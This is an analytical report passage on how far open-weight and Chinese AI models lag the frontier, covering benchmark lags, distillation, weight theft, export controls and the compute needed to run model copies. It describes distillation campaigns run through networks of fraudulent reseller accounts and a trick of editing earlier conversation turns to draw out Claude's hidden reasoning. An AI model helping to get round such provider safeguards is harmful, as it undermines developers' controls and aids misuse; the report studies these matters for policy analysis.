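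The measured lag also depends on whether a model's release is dated from its announcement or from when the public can download it. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that Z.ai held back the public release of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks after announcing it, to carry out more security checks. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. Eleven days is a small part of a six-month lag, but it would add about a quarter to Kimi K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

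### The direction since 2023

The case for a narrowing lag comes mainly from SemiAnalysis. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with a closed model that introduced something new, and measures how long open-weight models took to match that first model. By its account, the time has halved with each era. Matching o1 took 8.5 months, and matching Claude Opus 4.5, the first model of the latest era, took 4.8. But the trend rests on only three data points, and SemiAnalysis chose where each era began and which tests to use. The method also measures only how long open models take to match the first model or two of an era, while the leading developers go on to release better ones. SemiAnalysis notes that Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on its composite score, but that its staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

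| Models and period | Type of test | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | General | about 8 | CAISI, in Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
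| Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Between 2023 and January 2025 the lag narrowed. Open-weight and Chinese models both took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while R1 took just over four months to pass some of the marks o1-preview had set. Since then the data show no clear trend. The threshold analysis of 17 benchmarks found a growing lag, but it measures the growth from R1, which caught up unusually quickly and makes later lags look long by comparison. AISI found a shrinking lag in hacking, but its starting point is the average for the first nine months of 2025, much of which came after R1. Epoch AI's later figure for hacking does not continue that decline, though the two used different tests. Most results for 2026 fit a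 lag of four to eight months, with no steady direction.

The most recent estimate is lower. By Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights in November. That is the lag on release day, on a single index, so it should be shorter than Epoch AI's daily averages. It would take several more releases like it to show that the lag had narrowed.

The capability gap in hacking widened suddenly in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before that advance, so its lag of four to seven months looked better than the previous year's even though the best closed models had moved much further ahead. AISI cautions that its result does not predict how quickly open-weight models will repeat the April advance.

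### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these studies compare the trailing models with models that a developer has released or at least shown to selected testers. Epoch AI says this is one reason it may understate the lead, since the best-resourced developers do not always release their strongest models. Its May 2026 data include a mathematics system that Google DeepMind had not released, but give it no score on the index.

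Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of the delay between internal use and public release. scaling01 takes the dates from Anthropic's account of the model. Employees could use it from February 24, 2026, and selected partners could use it 42 days later, on April 7. The public got Claude Fable 5, a model of similar strength, on June 9, 105 days after employees got Mythos Preview. scaling01 warns that partners may have received a different version from the one employees used in February. SemiAnalysis counts 114 days from the end of training to Fable's release, but assumes that training ended in mid-February. Willison guesses that OpenAI's researchers worked with GPT-6 Astra before its release, which would be a second case, but he doesn't say exactly when their access began.

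Followers have delays of their own, so only the difference between the two should be added to the measured lag. If d₁ is the leader's delay before release and d₂ the follower's, the lag between the first working versions is

L + d₁ − d₂.

AISI's range of four to seven months can serve as L. If the leader waits 1.4 to 3.5 months, as Anthropic did for partners and the public respectively, and the follower waits half a month, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, the range becomes roughly five to ten months. This correction is rough because it rests on one case for each side, and Z.ai may have used GLM-5.3 internally for some time before announcing it.

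Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that this difference is probably the biggest reason Chinese developers appear to keep up. While American companies spend months testing a finished model, their Chinese competitors keep improving theirs. SemiAnalysis replies that such delays are nothing new, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. A constant delay makes followers look closer than they are, but only a lengthening delay could make the lag appear to shrink. scaling01 suspects that security concerns and legal uncertainty had led American developers to hold back more of their best work by the summer of 2026. Too few dates are public to check this.

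How much the internal frontier matters depends on who is trying to take power. A developer or government seeking global dominance could start using a model on the day it first worked, so the longer lag, measured from that day, is the relevant one. For a colonel with a downloaded model, and for those who might stop him, the relevant dates are when a capability becomes downloadable and when the defenders first get a model as good.

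The preparation window lies between those dates, and for Mythos Preview it began only when the partners gained access in April. In July, scaling01 projected from past trends that Chinese models would match its general capability in March 2027, 11 months later, with a range from late December 2026 to June 2027. Moonshot's own faster trend pointed to December. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have beaten both dates, since it matched Claude Fable 5.1, a newer Anthropic model, on Raschka's index in November. However, that index measures general ability, and Moonshot says it removed hacking data from the model before publishing it, so defenders may still have time to prepare for Mythos-level hacking.

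## How followers catch up: distillation, copying and open release

Followers have stayed within about four to eight months of the frontier despite having far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, and OpenAI spent even more. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how a developer with a tenth of the compute could keep up. It could invent better methods than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on the output of their models. All three save compute, but if leaders benefit equally, the tenfold gap remains, so Ho asks whether each route helps followers more.

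The followers are somewhat less handicapped than their total compute suggests. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve, so they can use more of their machines for training.

### Inventing and copying methods

Scarcity can make developers inventive. DeepSeek devised a way to cut the memory a model needs to process a long text, and a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Failed experiments also cost less when training runs are small, so a small developer can take risks that a leader might avoid. Moonshot says that changes in architecture, data and training made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

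The leaders are also improving. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the whole field was sixfold a year. That measures something different from Moonshot's figure of 2.5, but 2.5 is not evidence that Moonshot is inventing faster than its rivals. Leaders can run more experiments and check whether an idea still works at large scale. They also pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, a difference of about two to one even after allowing for lower prices in China. The transformer came from Google and the first reasoning models from OpenAI. Ho concludes that invention probably favours the leaders, although it is the only one of the three routes that could put a follower ahead.

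Lambert is more impressed by the followers. He thinks Chinese developers get much more out of their money, and that Kimi K3 should make people take more seriously the possibility that China will lead outright. But he suggests that they are efficient partly because catching up costs less than inventing. A developer that took the lead would lose that advantage.

Followers can copy a method quickly because knowing that it works saves them a lot of searching, as with OpenAI's o1. After Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar program within seven months from little more than an outline of the design. The team's program scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90%, and may have used half as much compute.

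A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps about three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move on in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying gave them what they needed. Methods also spread to leaders as well as followers. Lambert traces one design for handling long texts from academic work in late 2024 to the models of Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia by mid-2026, and Anthropic's engineers could read the same papers. Researchers who leave OpenAI for the French developer Mistral take their knowledge with them, but others move from universities to the richest companies. Ho doubts that this borrowing favours followers by anything close to a factor of ten.

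Staff moving between developers may matter less in the later stages. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people will know a developer's methods well enough to take them to a new employer.

### How distillation works

Distillation begins with a list of tasks. A follower that wanted a better programming model might write 100,000 programming problems, send them to the leader's model (the teacher) and store the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them. It would run the resulting programs and throw away those that failed. Then it would train its own model (the student) to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If the student gives probability q to the token that the teacher wrote next, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the penalty

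−ln q,

added up over all the tokens. A student that gives the right token a 20% chance has a penalty of 1.61, and one that gives it 80% has a penalty of 0.22. After enough examples, the student tends to solve new problems of the same kind much as the teacher would.

In its original, stricter sense, distillation uses the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token it chose. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the chosen text, or a few of the probabilities, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate all of them. A follower can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and reward the student for high marks.

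In 2025, DeepSeek published several smaller models that it had made by training models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 worked examples written by its reasoning model R1. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples came to about 4 billion tokens. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI reports for R1 and the smaller models on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Size is the number of parameters a model uses at any one time.

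| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much of R1's performance a distilled model keeps depends on the test. The smallest, which could fit on a phone, keeps most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME. Its GPQA score is less impressive than it looks, because guessing among the four answers to each question would get 25%. A reader who looked only at MATH might think the model had nearly caught up with R1.

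The savings in compute are just as uneven. Distilling R1 took several times less compute than ordinary training when measured on GPQA, and the saving was orders of magnitude larger on MATH. There is little evidence about broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5. In direct comparisons, people preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, though the smaller one did much worse on some tests.

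From this limited evidence Ho guesses, with low confidence by his own account, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. For a rough estimate of the effect on the lag, suppose that distillation cuts the compute followers need by a factor of three and saves leaders nothing, so that the effective gap falls from 10 to 3.3. In the earlier example, where efficiency improves sixfold and both sides triple their spending each year, the lag becomes ln 3.3 / ln 18 years, or about five months instead of 9.6. Five months is within the range that testers have measured, although the factor of three is only an assumption. If the leaders stopped distillation entirely, the lag in this example would drift back towards 9.6 months.

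Leaders also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they have to build the teacher model first. This makes distillation the only one of the three routes that clearly favours followers. However, Lambert argues that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own before it can reason well in many settings, so followers still have to build training environments and pay for the trial and error.

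### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers had gone through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

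The table lists Anthropic's count for each company. The third column uses Lambert's guess, quoted by Epoch AI, that one exchange might contain 10,000 tokens.

| Developer | Exchanges | Rough number of tokens | What the developer was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
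| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Work as an agent, programming, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | Programming as an agent, use of software tools |

MiniMax collected more than 30 times the 4 billion tokens that were apparently enough for the Qwen students, and Moonshot collected more than eight times that amount. DeepSeek's total was small, though requests to grade answers may be more useful than their length suggests. Lambert thinks the amount MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

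Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and reports from other firms, but it did not publish the records. It also has a stake in its conclusion that Chinese progress depends in significant part on American models and therefore does not show that export controls on chips have failed.

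Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusations in a long-running argument over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that when the US Commerce Department raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a normal technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. The article also describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which found that companies and universities were using American models to train small domestic ones, often for manufacturing, and that Beijing encouraged this. Distillation itself is legal, and the dispute is about false accounts and broken terms of service.

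Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3 and credits its new architecture. Lambert largely agrees. He read the technical material, met some of the team, and concluded in Interconnects that copying American models contributed a relatively small part at most. His evidence is indirect, since a good architecture doesn't rule out borrowed training data. But 34 billion tokens of Claude's answers could not by themselves have produced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

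In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to reconcile the two accounts. Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities and takes enormous computing power, while post-training refines particular skills and benefits most from another model's answers. Moonshot could have pretrained Kimi K3 itself and still used Claude's answers to teach it some programming habits. If Chan is right, blocking distillation would delay the smaller updates between flagship models more than the flagships themselves.

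### Attempts to stop distillation

By autumn, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, possibly by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. This was a twelvefold rise since February, though better detection could account for some of it. The Chinese companies denied the accusations or did not comment. OpenAI also said it had stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

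In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American government would consider sanctions and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed none of the developers over distillation. The companies took their own measures. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a trick that had helped them draw out Claude's reasoning.

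These defences seem to have had some effect. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, though it did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, distillation matters more to Z.ai's large models than Chan's distinction suggests.

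Moonshot reportedly responded to the new defences by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. A leader that blocks distillation therefore gains little unless its rivals do the same, and the leading developers have asked Congress for an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against it. Such cooperation would slow followers, but it would also bring the few companies at the frontier closer together. It would not prevent distillation from open-weight models, which requires no account. Once Moonshot has published a strong model, a defence ministry can use it to train a smaller one for its own purposes without anyone else knowing.

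### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets everything the model can do, including what its developer hides from customers. Theft could also reach models the developer hasn't released, which distillation can't. The thief doesn't need a training run, but running the stolen model takes as many machines as running the original. Meta's first LLaMA model is a small precedent for how quickly weights can leak. Somebody posted it on the internet in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers.

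Weights from a present-day frontier developer would be harder to steal, and a large intelligence agency would be more likely to succeed than a militia. The agency would also have good reason to keep the weights secret, because publishing them would give the model to its rivals. Theft would then give frontier AI to one or two more powerful actors, but not to most mid-tier ones.

### The suppliers and their reasons

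Most mid-tier actors use models that others have published rather than distilling or stealing frontier models. In June 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro released its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Technology companies do this too. Anysphere, the American firm behind the programming tool Cursor, based its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), which describes a congressional report on American dependence on Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, 60% of American use in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Price is a large part of the appeal, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

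On June 12 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities, and people all over the world briefly lost access to them. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the US government had never before applied export controls to an AI model. The next day Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model no border could cut off. The department later withdrew the controls, but *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), an opinion article in Turkey's Daily Sabah, cites the episode as a reason public services and defence should not depend on models that another country can switch off.

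Downloaded weights solve that problem only for the model a user already has. The next one depends on the supplier, and suppliers change their minds:

- Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open models were the way forward. The company later reportedly discussed dropping the open release of its largest Llama 4 model, and by April 2026 it planned to keep its next generation closed at first and publish versions of it "eventually".
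- Alibaba published most of its models but from mid-2024 kept the best ones closed. In July 2026 it announced that it would publish a version of Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters.
- Baidu had been committed to closed models until DeepSeek's success with R1, which it gave as a reason for publishing ERNIE 4.5.
- OpenAI, which had published no language model since GPT-2 in 2019, released two under the name gpt-oss in August 2025, both much smaller than its leading products.
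- Mistral publishes some of its models and sells access to others.
- Z.ai still publishes its models, though with a short delay in the case of GLM-5.3.

In Lambert's account, Chinese developers published their models because they needed users, attention and criticism, above all from Silicon Valley, and would otherwise have struggled to get them. This reason weakens as they succeed. A developer with more paying customers than it can serve, as Moonshot had after it launched Kimi K3, has less need to give its model away. If a follower ever took the lead, it might well keep its best models closed, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

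American developers have another reason to keep even their old models closed, because publishing them would make distillation easier. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that American open releases are isolated events that nobody can plan around. It proposes giving the leading developers their exemption from competition law if they commit to publishing capable models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks.

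Open release can also slow the leaders down. Dean Ball, who supports open models but works for OpenAI, calls them "inherently decelerationist". Lambert explains that cheap alternatives reduce what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, which leaves them less profit to invest and makes it harder to raise money. Lambert thinks the effect is real but too weak to push either company out of the top rank. In the framework of Pilz and colleagues, slower growth in the leaders' spending would help followers keep up.

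### Beijing's decision

The open-weight models closest to the frontier in 2026 came from a handful of companies, nearly all of them subject to the Chinese government. In July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing had not decided how to balance this with the security and control that Xi demanded in the same speech, though many observers took his support for open source as settled policy. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as a ban on public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026).

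On October 16 China's Ministry of Commerce published draft export controls. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), developers would need a licence to export the weights of any model that passed one of three thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold, as the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. Already published models were exempt, which gave companies a reason to publish quickly, but from October 16 companies had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

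The draft falls short of a ban. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government promised simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source AI. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about three trillion parameters, 19 days after the draft appeared. But the rules would let officials stop a release whenever they chose. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) had already described where policy seemed to be heading, with developers publishing basic models freely, submitting frontier models for a security review, and keeping the most sensitive models inside China.

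The ministry says it worries that hostile groups could use the models to attack critical infrastructure. This is reasonable, and much the same concern led Washington to restrict Anthropic's models in June. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) emphasises that governments have little power over weights that are already public. Control therefore has to come earlier, at the few points where a state can still intervene.

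The United States is trying to intervene at one of those points, the supply of computing power. Since November 19, overseas data centres have needed a licence to rent advanced American computing power to Chinese companies above a threshold equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that losing all its foreign computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from six months to more than a year. If each release were still as close to the frontier on launch day, doubling the interval to 12 months would add three months to the average lag of anyone who relied on Moonshot, and six months to their lag just before each new release.

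### If the best models stay private

Restricting access to a model prevents followers from distilling it, because they need its outputs to train on. The public waited 105 days for a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview, and a delay like that adds directly to a follower's lag in anything it learns from the leader's output. Because of the public model's safeguards, followers could also learn programming from it far more easily than breaking into networks. To match Mythos in hacking, they would probably have to train that skill themselves.

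Lambert thinks it is safest for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. This delay allows more time to prepare, but it also lengthens the period in which a developer's leaders, and any officials they work with, have capabilities that nobody else can examine or match. If leading developers began to keep their best models permanently private and used them mainly for research, followers could no longer use distillation to reach the capabilities that matter most for global dominance.

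A halt to open model releases would affect mid-tier actors more slowly. If only one developer stopped, its users could switch to the next best open model and fall perhaps a few months behind. If Beijing stopped all the leading Chinese developers, users would depend on what Mistral and American developers chose to release. A security service could keep using its old copies, so its chances of seizing power at home might hardly change at first. But its country would become less able to stand up to a frontier state with every new model it could not get.

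Many governments would probably start to rent access to models instead of downloading them. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the Chinese draft does not restrict access through websites and programming interfaces. A ministry could therefore still use the newest Chinese models as a customer, but it would need a foreign company's continued permission, which it did not need with downloaded weights. A Lawfare article compares this with the telephone networks that Chinese firms built in Africa on generous terms. Ethiopia took years to regain some bargaining power over its supplier, and did so only with the help of a second Chinese supplier.

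## What a copied model is worth without a large computing fleet

Once a ministry has downloaded a model's weights, nobody abroad can take them back, but the ministry still needs chips to run them. In the later stages, an actor's strength will depend on how many copies of a model it can run, how fast and for how long. Two governments with the same model could therefore have very different amounts of AI labour.

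### The price of a token and the price of a task

Companies that rent out models usually charge by the token. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) implies a much slower decline of roughly threefold a year, with the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 becoming about 60 times cheaper in 45 months. Part of the difference may be that prices fall fastest soon after a capability appears, while Mozilla's figure covers almost four years. Prices can also rise. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens to 2.3 to 4.6 times their previous level, the first list-price increase Mozilla found for an open model.

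The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, and many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model uses five times as many tokens, the task costs half as much. Models of similar ability can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B used 98 million output tokens on a set of tests, while Google's Gemma 4 31B used 39 million and scored only three points lower.

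*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the price of a task more closely by comparing the cost of running whole benchmarks. The price of a given score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or software engineering fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. But much of the progress in top scores came from models that cost more to run, so the newest capability may cost more to use even as last year's gets cheaper. Part of the fall in prices came from competition between providers, which doesn't lower costs for a state that already owns its chips.

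### What runs on a single graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use might be somewhat longer.

The finding still roughly held in April 2026. Artificial Analysis rated Qwen3.5 27B, which could run on a laptop when compressed, level with GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5 was then eight months old. Qwen scored higher than GPT-5 on agentic tasks but much lower on a test of factual knowledge, which small models have less room to store. The best closed models had by then reached 57 points on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with Qwen's 42.

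Ordinary hardware can thus do much more each year without closing the gap. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the score of the best open model that runs on one type of laptop rose 4.7-fold between May 2024 and May 2026. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single graphics card scored 23 points below. An armed faction can run the smaller model on a single card in a rented house, but only a few copies at once.

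### What Kimi K3 needs

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 103 billion of them for each token. Different tokens need different parts, so the whole model has to stay in memory. AMD (2026) reports that the compressed weights take up 1.56 terabytes and fit on one server with eight of its own MI355X chips, with room left for a text of a million tokens.

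Many organisations can afford one such server. Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, advertises eight Nvidia B300 chips, enough to run Kimi K3, at about $46.72 an hour, or roughly $409,000 a year. A security service with a modest budget could pay that, but it would also need engineers. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% of developers named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named the difficulty of deploying them.

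The model is far more expensive to run on older chips. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, a million tokens cost $4.85 on Nvidia's H200 chips and between $0.054 and $0.22 on its newer GB300 racks, depending on speed. An H200 costs about half as much per hour as a GB300 chip, but it produced far fewer tokens, so each token cost 22 to 90 times as much.

The connections between chips account for some of these differences. In 192 simulated set-ups, *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) found that communication between chips took up an average of 89.4% of Kimi K3's running time. The slowest set-up took almost 16 times as long as the fastest. The simulations deliberately included poor arrangements, so a competent operator would do better than the average. Still, a state that joined several thousand second-hand chips with ordinary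 networking equipment might get only a small part of the output it would expect from that many.

### How many copies a mid-tier state could run

A calculation for Kimi K3 shows how large the difference in run-time compute could be. Suppose a mid-tier state rents 5,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* gives a price of $2.26 per chip per hour from specialised cloud companies, so the state would pay about $99 million a year. When each user receives 50 tokens a second, one chip handles 4,579 tokens a second in total.

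That total appears to include both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. An AI agent rereads long files and its own earlier work, so most of the total is probably input. If one token in ten is output, as assumed in this example, each chip runs about nine copies.

The leading developer in the example is about the size of OpenAI. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world's total AI computing power at the start of 2026 as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The example assumes that the developer has 10% of this total, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, and uses half of its share to run finished models. It counts one GB200 as 2.5 H100s, based on the chips' rated speeds.

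| Step | Mid-tier state | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in H100 equivalents | 12,500 | 1,500,000 |
| Share that runs finished models | 100% | 50% |
| Equivalent number of GB200 chips | 5,000 | 300,000 |
| Total tokens per second | 23 million | 1.4 billion |
| Copies, each writing 50 tokens a second | 46,000 | 2.7 million |

The developer can run 60 times as many copies as the state. The number of copies is very uncertain. If only one token in a hundred were output, the state would have 4,600 and the developer about 270,000, but the ratio would still be 60 because the same assumption applies to both. The ratio would change if the developer's chips ran models better or worse than their rated speed suggests. A developer would also use its own models, which might need more computing power per token but do better work.

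The ratio is probably already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold because newer chips suit that work better. If the developer's fleet grew 2.6-fold while the state added nothing, the ratio would be about 150 after a year.

Even so, 46,000 copies would be a lot of labour for a small state. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 220,000 full-time American workers. Whether they could replace that many people depends on how well the model does the work.

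The state can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. SemiAnalysis measured a total of only 1,247 tokens a second per chip when each user received 150 tokens a second. The state could then run each copy three times as fast, but it could run only about 4,200 of them, a drop of more than 90%. In a contest where reaction time matters, such as defending a network during an attack, the developer could run many copies at the higher speed.

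### Who has the chips

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, where 72% of new AI compute has gone since 2022, according to Epoch AI. About 10% has gone to China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% to all other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

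A data centre's location doesn't determine who controls it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, therefore ask three questions about a country: how much AI compute is on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. They studied nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had hardware for training. The count leaves out private clusters and national supercomputers, so it understates what some of the other countries have.

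A country can have a data centre on its soil without controlling the company that runs it or the supply of chips inside. Washington has influence over both Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, even when Microsoft's data centre is near Lisbon and uses Nvidia's chips. The European Union is trying to change who operates such centres through its Cloud and AI Development Act, which sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter demands for European ownership where the work is more sensitive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. Most European operators would still use American chips. The Gulf monarchies have more money to spend than most mid-tier actors, but their largest projects also depend on American chips and on Washington's permission to export them.

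Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell governments some form of "sovereign" AI. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products give buyers more control over infrastructure, data and the models they run locally, but often leave them dependent on foreign suppliers in different ways. A government might run a data centre with its own staff and still need the seller for repairs, software and the next generation of chips.

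Renting computing power from a foreign cloud company is quicker than building a data center, but the company can close the account. The United States and China can also require their companies to hand over data stored abroad. An elected government might accept those risks, but an intelligence chief planning a coup would have more reason to run the model on a server he controls.

### Export controls

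American export controls affect mid-tier actors mainly by limiting their Chinese suppliers. Without a licence, an overseas data centre can rent a Chinese company up to about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. On the example's assumptions, that equals 300 GB200 chips, enough to run about 2,700 copies of Kimi K3. This would be useful for a small business, but far too little for a developer that trains large models and serves customers around the world.

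Chinese chips can't yet fill the shortage. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. One obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which keeps a model's weights close to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over that period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from almost threefold to ninefold. These figures imply that Nvidia's output in 2028 would still have about 100 times the computing power of Huawei's. The 11-fold difference in memory may be a better guide to their capacity for running finished models, which depends heavily on memory.

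The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the export controls. It calculated that three million H200s exported to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Kimi K3 is expensive to run on H200s, which suggests that these chips would add less capacity for running the largest models than their rated speed implies. Better software might reduce that cost, and the chips could still be valuable for training.

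Huawei is the obvious alternative chip supplier for a mid-tier state that Washington distrusts, but it will have few chips to sell abroad as long as Chinese developers are short of them.

### Tasks that need few chips

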